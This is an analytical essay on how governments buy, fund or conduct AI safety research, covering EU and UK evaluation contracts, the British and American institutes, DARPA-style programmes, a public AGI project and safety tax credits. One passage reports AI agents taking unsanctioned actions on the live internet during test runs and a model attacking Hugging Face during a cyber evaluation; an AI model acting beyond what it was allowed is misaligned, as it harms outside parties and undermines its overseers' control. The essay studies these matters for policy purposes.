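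The government might respond by paying only for difficult questions, meaning ones that current models usually get wrong. But a question with a mistaken answer key will pass this test very reliably, because a model that gives the right answer will be marked wrong. The supplier can therefore be paid for questions that only seem difficult because it was careless with the answer key.

Having different people write the questions and check the answers is safer. Holmström and Milgrom recommend grouping tasks by how easily the employer can measure them, so that people whose work is easy to measure can have strong incentives without neglecting other tasks. A government could pay a supplier for each question that a separate team of virologists accepts. The virologists would check the answers and be paid by the day, so they would earn the same whether they accepted a question or rejected it.

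The British government has wanted more evaluations as well as better ones. Contracts Finder (2025), a government procurement site, lists a £2.3 million contract, from October 2024 to March 2025, to run a fund that would buy outside evaluations and "massively increase the number of evaluations in [the AI Security Institute's] suite". A larger suite helps when new models soon master old tests, but an institute buying evaluations that quickly needs enough experts to check them.

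### Europe's €9 million tender

The European Commission has tried a more flexible kind of contract. Its AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, and in 2025 it sought outside help to assess the risks those models pose. It divided the tender, "Technical Assistance for AI Safety", into six lots so that specialists could bid for just one. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the value of each lot.

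| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

These add up to €9.08 million, matching the total in Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. licitatia.ro's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (2025), a Romanian listing of the July notice, gives a slightly higher estimate of €9.33 million. Either sum is modest. Six organisations share Lot 1, which comes to about €600,000 a year over three years and might pay for four or five specialists.

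In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asked the suppliers for the five risk lots to do broadly the same work. They were to hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. They were then to fit existing public tests into that framework, develop new tools private to the Commission, and write a standard procedure for assessing a model. They were also to brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and methods.

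The workshops are a clever way to deal with an incomplete contract. Officials in 2025 could not know which biological tests would be useful in 2028, so they bought a process for deciding. The supplier has two verifiable duties, to hold the workshops and to deliver a risk model, but the AI Office helps decide what the model contains. Each lot also includes on-demand work for complex questions. This work includes red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people do something dangerous.

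This flexibility has limits. The Commission opened the tender in May 2025, set a 25 August deadline for bids and awarded contracts late that year. Work on the sociotechnical lot began in January 2026 and will run until the end of 2028. The on-demand work can adapt to new models during that time, but it must stay within a budget that the Commission fixed before it knew what those models could do.

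Specialists won much of the work. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the winners of Lot 1 are a consortium of FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety and leads the group, SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. FAR.AI also does red-teaming as a subcontractor on Lot 4.

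The Commission hired METR, Epoch AI and Equistamp for the work on loss of control, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). METR and Epoch AI are non-profits that measure what AI systems can do. The sociotechnical work went to a team led by Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose models. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

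SecureBio had already won a contract to develop biological evaluations for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as SecureBio (2026) reports. For the Commission it will adapt existing tests, develop new ones, compare AI systems with human experts and check the quality of the work. The same organisation will therefore write the tests and check them. That is less worrying if its pay doesn't depend on how many questions it writes, but the AI Office would still be wise to have someone else check a sample.

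One of the tests SecureBio brings is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. In the 2025 paper that introduced it, expert virologists correctly answered 22 percent of questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent. The experts' score provides a baseline for interpreting the model's. The comparison does not establish that a novice with o3 could grow a dangerous virus, since laboratory work also takes manual skill. An uplift study would give better evidence of that, but it is much more expensive.

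Suppliers in such a small field often have ties to the companies whose models they assess. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its stated safeguards include refusing payment from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers, and disclosing any conflict it can't remove. It accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models. Under the EU's general procurement rules, the Commission can reject a bidder whose conflicting interests could harm its work. But if the Commission rejected every bidder with ties to a developer, it might have few experienced ones left.

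### Getting in, and getting out

SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, argued before the deadline that AI tenders routinely go to the same consultants because they understand the paperwork. He advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to find a partner, and thought any bidder would need at least one substantial past project. His company would benefit from such worries, though he offered the safety community free help. The outcome was better than he feared, since FAR.AI and METR are the kind of organisation he wanted to see apply.

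His advice about partners still makes sense because much of the cost of bidding doesn't depend on the size of the contract. Suppose a bid takes €30,000 of staff time and one in five succeeds. A supplier must then make €150,000 on each contract it wins to pay for its bids. That is 12.5 percent of a €1.2 million lot but 75 percent of a €200,000 contract. A small organisation can avoid most of this cost by becoming a subcontractor. The lead bidder handles the paperwork, but it also negotiates with the government and decides who gets which part of the work.

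Small contracts therefore tend to need a simpler procedure. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as Britain's institute was then called, bought cyber evaluation and advisory work for £293,151 by direct award, which means without a competition (Contracts Finder, 2024). *Auctions versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) found that private builders in Northern California negotiated almost half of their contracts instead of auctioning them, especially for complex projects. This was partly because an auction discourages a contractor from pointing out flaws in the design before it has won. A government has a stronger reason than a private builder to hold a competition, because its officials are spending other people's money.

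Without competition, the government may find it hard to change suppliers later. In August 2024 it awarded £200,000 to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, after receiving one tender. The justification published on Find a Tender, another procurement site, was that only Mila could supply the services, for technical reasons. The following May, Find a Tender (2025) recorded a £720,000 award to Mila to deliver the next International AI Safety Report. In a notice before that award, DSIT (2025) cited Mila's success with the earlier editions, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

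The higher price may reflect more work, and replacing a team that had done well would have been risky. But each contract gives the current supplier experience that its rivals lack, so it looks even more like the only possible choice next time. Economists call this lock-in. A government can limit lock-in by paying a second supplier for a small part of the work, so that it has an alternative.

The Commission's separate lot for testing software could also make the risk teams easier to replace. If every team had built its own software, the AI Office would have struggled to replace any of them. With a common system, a new biology team can run its tests on the same software as the old one. But the supplier of that system becomes harder to replace, so the Commission should make sure that it owns the code or at least has the right to let another company maintain it.

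Owning the questions also helps a government keep them secret. If a test becomes public, its answers can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then do well because it remembers them. To check for this, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new questions in the style of a popular public test for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, although the leading models showed little difference. A developer could also deliberately train a model on a known safety test.

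The Commission's private tools reduce the risk that a developer will prepare for the tests, and the British contract with RAND similarly gives the government ownership of the results and the final decision on publication. The Virology Capabilities Test offers less protection because developers already use it and report their scores. But outside researchers cannot find mistakes in a test they have never seen, so a buyer that keeps its questions secret should pay independent experts to review them under a confidentiality agreement.

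The government should also buy the instructions for running the test along with the questions. Otherwise, it will own a test that only the original supplier can run properly. A new team needs to know how the supplier prompted the model, how many attempts it allowed and how it graded ambiguous answers.

### Letting suppliers choose the topic

A government can avoid some of these difficulties by describing its aim and asking suppliers to propose ways to achieve it. The US Air Force has tried this alongside ordinary specifications, and *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong, 2021) compares the results.

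Like other large US research agencies, the Air Force must reserve part of its research budget for small businesses. It had traditionally awarded this money through competitions on "conventional" topics, in which officials described the technology they wanted. In 2018 it added "open" topics, in which companies could propose any technology that might be useful to it. An initial open award was typically worth $50,000 and lasted three months, whereas a conventional one was worth about $150,000.

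As in the study of NIH grants, Howell and colleagues compared applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. Winning an open competition raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital by roughly 5 percentage points. It raised the chance of a defence contract outside the small-business programme by roughly 7 points, which suggests that the military had found a use for the technology. Winners of open competitions also patented more. Winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes, even though the award was larger. It did make a company more likely to win further awards from the small-business programme.

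Part of the difference comes from who applied. Open topics attracted younger companies with less experience of defence work, which may gain more from any award. But among the conventional topics, awards seem to have done more good where the Air Force gave a less narrow description of what it wanted. This suggests that leaving room for companies' own ideas also helped.

The case for applying this to AI safety is only moderately strong. Venture capital is a reasonable sign of success for a drone company that also has civilian customers, but investors may ignore an excellent method for detecting deception if nobody will pay for it. The study also did not test whether open topics are better at answering a question the government already has. If the AI Office must decide whether a particular model crosses a threshold for biological risk, it needs that specific assessment. An open competition would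 suit it better when it doesn't yet know how to measure a risk. It could offer twenty companies €50,000 each, €1 million in total, to propose and try out a method, and then write a proper specification for the best ones.

### Managers who can stop a project

Some agencies deliberately start with an incomplete plan and give one person the power to change it. DARPA, the model for these agencies, hires scientists and engineers as programme managers, usually for three to five years. Each manager defines a problem, pays several teams to try different approaches and divides the work into phases. After each phase, the manager can expand a project, redirect it or stop funding it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which began work in 2023, gives its programme directors similar freedom.

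Stopping early can make an otherwise bad bet worthwhile. Suppose a new alignment method costs £1 million to develop and has a 10 percent chance of producing something worth £8 million. Paying for all of it at once loses £200,000 on average. Now suppose that a first phase costing £200,000 would show whether the method works. The government pays the other £800,000 only if it does, so the expected gain is

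0.1 × (£8 million − £0.8 million) − £0.2 million = £520,000.

The calculation depends on the manager reading the results correctly. If she can't tell a promising project from a hopeless one and continues them all, the government is back to losing £200,000 on each.

The power to stop also helps when a contract doesn't cover a new situation. US government contracts normally let the government end them for its own convenience, as long as it pays for the work already done and the reasonable costs of closing down. This makes it harder for a supplier to insist on better terms, because the manager can offer a revised plan and end the contract if the supplier asks too much. This works best if she has been funding another team on the same problem.

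An agency can commit money in stages, as ARIA planned to do in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. For one part of the programme, ARIA planned to pay several teams to develop proposals over a few months, then choose one group to receive £18 million. The small initial payments would let ARIA see the teams at work before committing the larger sum. They would also compensate the teams for preparation that rejected grant applicants do unpaid.

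The threat of termination can also make suppliers cautious, just as short renewable grants discourage researchers from exploring. A programme manager can reduce this problem by distinguishing good ideas that failed from poor effort, but suppliers have to trust her to do so. She will probably leave within five years, and they can't be sure her successor will judge the project the same way.

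## What does a government gain and lose by doing the research itself?

A programme manager can stop a contractor's project, but a government that employs the researchers can also move them to a different problem without negotiating. If a new model is unexpectedly good at hacking, the head of a public laboratory can assign six people to study it the next morning.

The same power lets a minister end a line of research or keep its results secret. So the value of in-house research depends partly on how a government uses its control, and Britain and the United States have used theirs very differently.

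### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a £100 million government taskforce. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025, when ministers gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. It is a directorate of the technology department, DSIT, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so it has no separate legal existence.

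According to DSIT's annual report (2026), the institute has just over 100 technical staff, who have tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. They also have priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, so the institute's own budget understates what its research costs.

Staff at the AI Security Institute can report a worrying test result to people with the power to act on it in one phone call. The institute lists an interim director who used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a chief technology officer who also advises the prime minister. An outside supplier would normally send its report to the official who manages its contract.

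Another advantage is that an in-house team can use secret information. In the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister argued that government has classified intelligence that industry cannot replicate. An in-house team can build a test around a real attack by a hostile state, which officials could hardly describe in a public tender. But governments also give security clearances to contractors, so doing this work in-house is convenient rather than necessary. The minister conceded that industry has strengths in speed and engineering talent, and concluded that neither side could manage alone.

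### What the institute has found

Some of the institute's best-known work uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), its researchers tested seven models on a range that imitated a company's network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which they estimated would take a human expert about 14 hours.

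The researchers gave each model the same budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, and the best run reached 22 steps. The models did much worse on a second range that imitated an industrial control system.

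When Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview that spring, the institute could test it on the same simulated company network without writing a new contract. Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. The network had no human defenders, so the result does not show that Mythos could do the same to a well-protected company.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured how far chatbots could change people's political opinions. Researchers from the institute and several universities had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

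A company that sells chatbots would have little reason to publish that finding, and a company that tests them for developers might worry about losing customers. But a university could have published it, and university researchers helped do the work. The case for in-house research is stronger for the cyber tests, which need to be ready whenever a new model appears.

The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for testing AI systems. A private supplier would usually want to charge for such software or keep it from competitors. But nobody has compared the institute's output with what contractors or grant holders could have produced for the same money.

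Testing dangerous abilities can itself do damage. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) took unsanctioned actions on the live internet during some of the institute's test runs. OpenAI had a more serious accident the same month. It disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. METR later reported that the agents involved had been undergoing a cyber evaluation.

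A sealed range reduces this danger but makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker would use the internet. In-house testing also creates an accountability problem. The government can investigate a contractor whose test harms a stranger and end its contract, but officials have a reason to play down harm caused by their own team. Professional Security reports that the October Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue agents. That unit could also investigate the institute's accidents, if it did not answer to the same managers.

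### Knowing what to buy

A government that plans to contract out most of its safety research still needs some researchers of its own. In the earlier example of a project with harmful shortcuts but valuable ideas, contracting produced a gain of 3.10 when officials could recognise a good idea, but only 0.10 when they could not.

Most officials would be somewhere in between. Let φ be the share of an improvement's value that they recognise and are willing to bargain over. The contractor expects to receive half of that share, so it puts less effort into improvements when φ is low. Using the same formulas as before, the total gain is

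0.1 + 4φ − φ².

At φ = ½, this comes to 1.85. If each unit is worth £100,000, the gain from each contract rises by £125,000 when experts help the department recognise all of the value instead of half. A team of five that costs £1 million a year would pay for itself with eight such contracts a year.

The numbers are invented, but the experts cost about the same however much research the government buys, while their value grows as it buys more. This is the "informed buyer" argument for in-house research, and it justifies a small team more easily than a large laboratory.

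A government that does some research itself may be better at judging the work it buys than one that only hires advisers to read other people's reports. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argue in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that companies learn to recognise and use outside knowledge partly by doing research themselves. Someone who has recently built a cyber range is more likely to notice when a supplier has left out the difficult part. Good researchers may also be reluctant to take a job that only involves checking other people's work.

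The AI Security Institute combines these roles by having its own researchers advise the teams it funds through grants. But experts who also do research can be biased when deciding what to fund. They may prefer proposals that resemble their own work, or resist funding outsiders when the money could pay for another colleague. An independent panel, like the one that chose the Alignment Project's winners, can help choose between proposals, but it doesn't decide how much money the institute keeps for its own staff.

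### The budget

The institute's planned budget was £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, according to DSIT (2025). A footnote describes the £240 million for those last four years as funding to "maintain current operations". With inflation at 2 percent a year, however, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy only what £55.4 million bought in 2025/26, which is 16 percent less than the institute's budget that year. The loss would be greater if researchers' pay rose faster than other prices.

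The October 2026 Budget added £120 million to this plan. HM Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover, although it gave a three-year period for the AI Economics Institute's increase in the same announcement. The table shows what would happen if the AI Security Institute received its extra money evenly over three years from April 2027.

| | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
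| Original plan | £66m | £60m | £60m | £60m |
| Original plan, in 2025/26 prices | £66m | £58.8m | £57.7m | £55.4m |
| With the extra money | £66m | £60m | £100m | £100m |
| With the extra money, in 2025/26 prices | £66m | £58.8m | £96.1m | £92.4m |

On that assumption, the institute would have 40 percent more purchasing power in 2029/30 than in 2025/26, instead of 16 percent less. In its Budget submission, techUK, the technology industry's trade body, had asked for an increase in the institute's funding (*Budget Bytes*, 2026). The request is less surprising given that the institute tests the industry's products but has no power to regulate them.

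The institute may find it harder to spend the money than to get it. If each technical post costs £200,000 a year, including pension and support, an extra £40 million would pay for 200 more people, tripling the technical staff. DSIT's plan allows the department to take money from programmes that underspend, so the institute could lose some of its increase if it hires too slowly.

### Pay, hiring and initiative

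The institute has advertised senior technical jobs at up to £145,000, about half of it an allowance on top of the usual civil service salary. Anthropic has advertised research jobs at more than $300,000 (about £224,000), excluding any company shares.

The American government also struggles to match private salaries. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress in July 2026 that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reports. He suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty", or limited periods of public service. Federal agencies are also slow to hire, taking about 100 days on average to fill a job in 2023.

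A researcher gives up less income by working for the government for two years than by spending a whole career there on lower pay. But if she expects to return to a developer afterwards, she may hesitate to write that its most profitable model is dangerous. The government could require her to wait a year after leaving before working for any company whose model she had tested. That would reduce the conflict of interest but also make the job harder to fill.

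Freedom to publish can partly make up for lower pay. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual biologists had received. Employers that let scientists take part in open research, including by publishing, tended to offer lower salaries. A public laboratory that keeps its research secret may therefore have to pay its scientists more.

Pay is a weak incentive for public employees, and they also keep little of the value of their own ideas, as the ownership model predicts. Some researchers will therefore develop their ideas elsewhere, as the founders of Resolution are doing.

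### Political change in America

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within NIST, the federal agency that develops technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to support American competitiveness. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the old standards would no longer limit innovators, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

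The new remit still included a good deal of safety research. CAISI was to test whether AI systems could threaten national security, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, and help companies develop voluntary security standards. Despite the change of name, its staff continued to test frontier models much as before, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

But giving an agency responsibility for both safety and competitiveness can weaken its officials' incentives. Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, show that officials may work harder when their agency has a clear and narrow mission, because good results are then better evidence of their ability and help their careers. An official who finds a serious fault in an American model has succeeded at safety testing, but her superiors may think she has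 damaged competitiveness.

CAISI is also much smaller than the British institute. It had less than a third as many staff, and Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer puts its funding at about $15 million because it also had a $10 million loan to spend over two years. The loan explains why Transformer estimates that the British institute has almost six times as much money, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the ratio at about eight to one. A bill in Congress would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

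In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a report that officials had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. His successor left three months later. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By November CAISI had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still had no permanent director.

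Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously, so this claim is less certain than the changes of leadership, which are public. Critics fear that officials could alter the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

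A government gains little from in-house expertise if its leaders ignore it. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the administration restricted their export, but Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision.

A law could make such a body harder to close, which is one purpose of Obernolte's bill, but that alone would not protect the body's findings. Congress could also give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its results by a set deadline, with exceptions for information that would help an attacker. Britain's institute has had more political support, but as a directorate it has little formal protection if that support disappears, and DSIT describes its own four-year budget figures as a guide.

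### Public laboratories with private managers

Some governments own a laboratory but pay a company to run it. Sandia National Laboratories designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons and does other security research. The Department of Energy owns its main sites and equipment, and a subsidiary of the engineering company Honeywell has run it since 2017. Lockheed Martin ran it before that, and AT&T from 1949 to 1993.

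The department sets the laboratory's missions, approves its plans and can hire a different operator when the contract ends. The operator employs the scientists and manages their daily work. Because the scientists are not civil servants, the operator can pay them closer to private-sector salaries. The department still oversees the cost of this pay because it reimburses the operator's costs.

This arrangement avoids much of the hold-up problem that the power plant and the coal mine face. If the operator demands too much, the government can replace it and keep the buildings and equipment. Most of the scientists can keep their jobs under the new operator, as they did when Honeywell took over. The government therefore keeps residual control rights over the laboratory without managing it day to day.

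Sandia is also a federally funded research and development center, a type of American research organisation that can see sensitive government information ordinary contractors cannot. In return, such a centre must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies for other work. Some centres, including several run by RAND, use the operator's own premises. The government sponsors these centres but does not own them, so changing operators would be harder.

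An AI safety laboratory on Sandia's model could pay more than the civil service and still do classified work. It would not make sense for a frontier developer to run it, because the developer would be managing tests of its own products. Even an operator with no AI products would have an interest in keeping the contract. In 2015 the Lockheed Martin subsidiary that ran Sandia paid almost $4.8 million to settle allegations that it had used federal money to lobby for a noncompetitive extension of its contract.

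Britain tried this arrangement at its nuclear weapons laboratory, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, and then abandoned it. A consortium led by Lockheed Martin ran the laboratory until July 2021, when the defence ministry took direct ownership of the company that operates it. Private management also gives only limited protection from politics, because politicians who cannot dismiss Sandia's scientists can still change what the government pays them to study.

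### Should a government build its own AI?

The British and American institutes study AI models that companies have built. A government could go further and develop an advanced system itself, putting safety ahead of speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines this idea in a model of companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks.

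Each company in the model divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe but delays its system. The model assumes that being first is extremely valuable and that a catastrophe would hurt every company, whoever caused it.

Dividing the same resources among more companies makes the race more dangerous, because each company puts a larger share of its own into speed. With enough competitors, companies keep racing even if they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because one that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe but would have given up its chance of winning.

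Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can help "in some environments". The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of them work, explains that such a project could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. In the model, a company that convincingly commits to going slowly gives its rivals a reason to slow down too.

One objection is that a public project could become just another competitor. A simple calculation, separate from the paper's model, shows how much the risk of catastrophe depends on the companies' response. Suppose someone will certainly build AGI, and the public project has a 10 percent chance of building it first. If it does, the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent, compared with 20 percent if a private company builds AGI first.

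| How the companies respond | Risk if a company wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| No public project | 20% | 20% |
| They do not change their plans | 20% | 18.5% |
| They slow down | 18% | 16.7% |
| They speed up | 23% | 21.2% |

The project makes the world less safe if it raises the risk from a private winner above about 21.7 percent. A fairly small reaction could therefore cancel its benefit. A project with a better chance of winning could still improve safety despite a larger reaction, but it would also be more likely to provoke one.

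In-house research might also prompt rival governments to start their own projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one side races towards AGI, its opponents become more likely to do the same. Even if a government describes its project as cautious, a rival could see it as a national effort to build a powerful technology.

Openness might help, because a rival is less likely to panic if it can see that the project is moving slowly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh, using another model of competing developers, find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. A public AI project would therefore have to give up some of the secrecy that makes in-house research attractive. It would also have to protect its model from theft, since a rival that stole it could use the public's investment to go faster.

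Later governments must also keep the promise to go slowly. The US institute was given its new priorities only 19 months after it was created. If companies expect a future president to tell a public project to win the race, its present caution gives them little reason to slow down. A government could avoid adding another competitor by taking over an existing developer instead, but its promises about that company would be open to the same doubt.

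Cost is a further obstacle. Anthropic alone had operating expenses of more than $12 billion last year, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. Matching that would take about three fifths of DSIT's average annual research budget for the next four years. A much cheaper project would alarm competitors less but would have almost no chance of building AGI first, so it could reduce the risk only by persuading others to slow down or by producing safety research that they chose to use.

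## What happens when public money goes to frontier developers?

A government that cannot afford to build a frontier model could pay a company that already has one to do more safety research on it. It could use a grant, a contract or a tax credit, which lets a company subtract part of its research spending from its tax bill. In each case, it would be relying on a company that knows far more about the work than the government does and makes its money by selling the models under study.

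### Why pay the developers?

Suppose a university team finds a way to detect deception in a small public model. The team needs a developer's permission to test the method on the most capable models, and must then persuade the developer to adopt it. The developer's own researchers could test the method on an unreleased model right away and build it into the next release.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed giving developers a tax credit for safety research. Explaining the proposal in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Iskandar Haykel argues that leading developers have the money, the expertise and the best access to the newest systems.

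Subsidizing frontier developers seems strange because they already have plenty of money. The law professor Yonathan Arbel responds in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) that the problem is how developers allocate their resources, not a lack of funds. In 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured. According to Arbel, the team received only 1 or 2 percent, and OpenAI disbanded it within a year.

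Arbel's precedent is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. The companies already had money, but the credit changed what they did with the next dollar, and hundreds of these drugs won approval in the following decades. (The act also gave each drug seven years of exclusive sales, so the credit can't take all the praise.)

A safety credit could do the same. If a research director has $10 million of computing time to assign, a product team might use it to produce something worth $11 million to the company, and a safety team something worth $9 million. A 25 percent credit would add $2.5 million to the safety team's option, bringing it to $11.5 million, so the director would choose the safety team. But if the product were worth $30 million, a real possibility at a company whose models sell well, the credit would not change the decision.

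Some theoretical work supports giving developers money even without earmarking it. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of the AGI race, companies rush more when there are more competitors. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a related result, that giving companies more resources can make the race safer, especially when there are few companies. Each company can then spend more on safety while it keeps working on capabilities.

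### The tax-credit proposals

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25 percent tax credit for research in eight areas: AI governance, security against attackers, robustness and fail-safes, fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI.

To qualify, a company would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before. It would also have to publish its findings, with redactions where needed for security, and keep an up-to-date public policy on how it manages risk as its models become more capable. The Treasury and the tax service would run the scheme, with advice from NIST and other agencies. The scheme would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

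*Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (Axios, March 2025) reported that the group wanted Republicans to put the credit into that year's big budget bill. In April 2026, Arbel was still describing a safety credit as something for policymakers to adopt.

The proposal does not make clear how much a company would get. Haykel imagines a developer with $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research. He takes 25 percent of the $40 million and calls that $10 million "tax-exempt". A $10 million tax credit would cut the company's tax bill by $10 million, but exempting $10 million of income would cut it by only $2.1 million at the federal corporate rate of 21 percent. His example also applies the 25 percent to all of the company's safety research, although he says the rule about rising spending is meant to avoid subsidising existing investments.

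A developer that makes a loss may owe no income tax. Haykel suggests letting such companies sell the credit or making it refundable, so that the government pays them in cash whatever part of the credit exceeds the tax they owe. A refundable credit is close to a grant that every eligible applicant receives. It needs no review panel, but it loses the panel's judgement about which projects are worth funding.

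*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes a broader scheme. They say developers spend tens or even hundreds of times as much on capabilities as on safety. Besides a credit for safety research, they propose tax breaks for customers who buy secure AI products, and would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety programmes. The abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), also lists tax penalties that escalate if a company fails to comply.

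Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed that draft, lists the spending it would reward: alignment research, tests against malicious attacks, work on explaining models' decisions, and staff training in secure design. The draft would also let the government reclaim these benefits if a company's system later suffered a serious safety failure. One advantage of this rule is that it depends on an event outsiders can see. But it would also give a company that discovered a fault in its own model one more reason to keep quiet about it. The threat is also small, because in most cases losing a credit of a few million dollars would matter much less to a developer than delaying a release.

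The tax break for customers would need a way to certify which models are safe. Arbel gives the example of a 10 percent credit on what a business pays to use a certified model. He points out that scores on many safety benchmarks rise and fall with a model's general capability. If certification relied on those benchmarks, the tax break would mostly reward customers for buying the most capable model, which they already want to do.

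Penalties are an unreliable way to fund public research because they bring in money only when a company does something wrong, such as causing an accident. A laboratory cannot hire people for five years on that basis.

### Work they would have done anyway

A funder can see what a developer spent on safety research last year and this year, but not what it would have spent without the credit. Suppose a company spent $100 million last year and would have spent $140 million this year anyway, because its business is growing. With the credit, it spends $150 million.

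| | Credit on the increase | Credit on all spending |
|---|---|---|
| Spending that earns the credit | $50 million | $150 million |
| Cost to the government at 25 percent | $12.5 million | $37.5 million |
| Extra research | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost per extra dollar of research | $1.25 | $3.75 |

Even in the cheaper version, four fifths of the credit pays for research that would have happened anyway. The credit can still be good value if an extra dollar of safety research is worth more than $1.25 to the public. A grant programme would match this version if 80 percent of its money paid for new work, and would match the credit on all spending if 27 percent did.

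Defenders say the rule about rising spending deals with this problem. The rule excludes companies whose safety budgets stay flat, but few budgets do in an industry growing this fast.

The rule also weakens the incentive it is supposed to protect. If a 25 percent credit covers only the increase over last year's spending, an extra $10 million this year earns the company $2.5 million now but raises next year's baseline by $10 million, which cuts next year's credit by $2.5 million. At an interest rate of 10 percent, that loss is worth $2.27 million today. The company gains about $230,000, a real subsidy of 2.3 percent instead of 25 percent, which is probably too little to prompt an extra $10 million of research.

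Congress could instead fix the baseline at what each company spent before the credit began. That restores the full 25 percent credit on every extra dollar, but the baseline soon goes out of date. If a company spending $100 million had planned to increase that by 40 percent a year anyway, it would spend $274 million in the third year and collect a credit of almost $44 million without doing anything extra.

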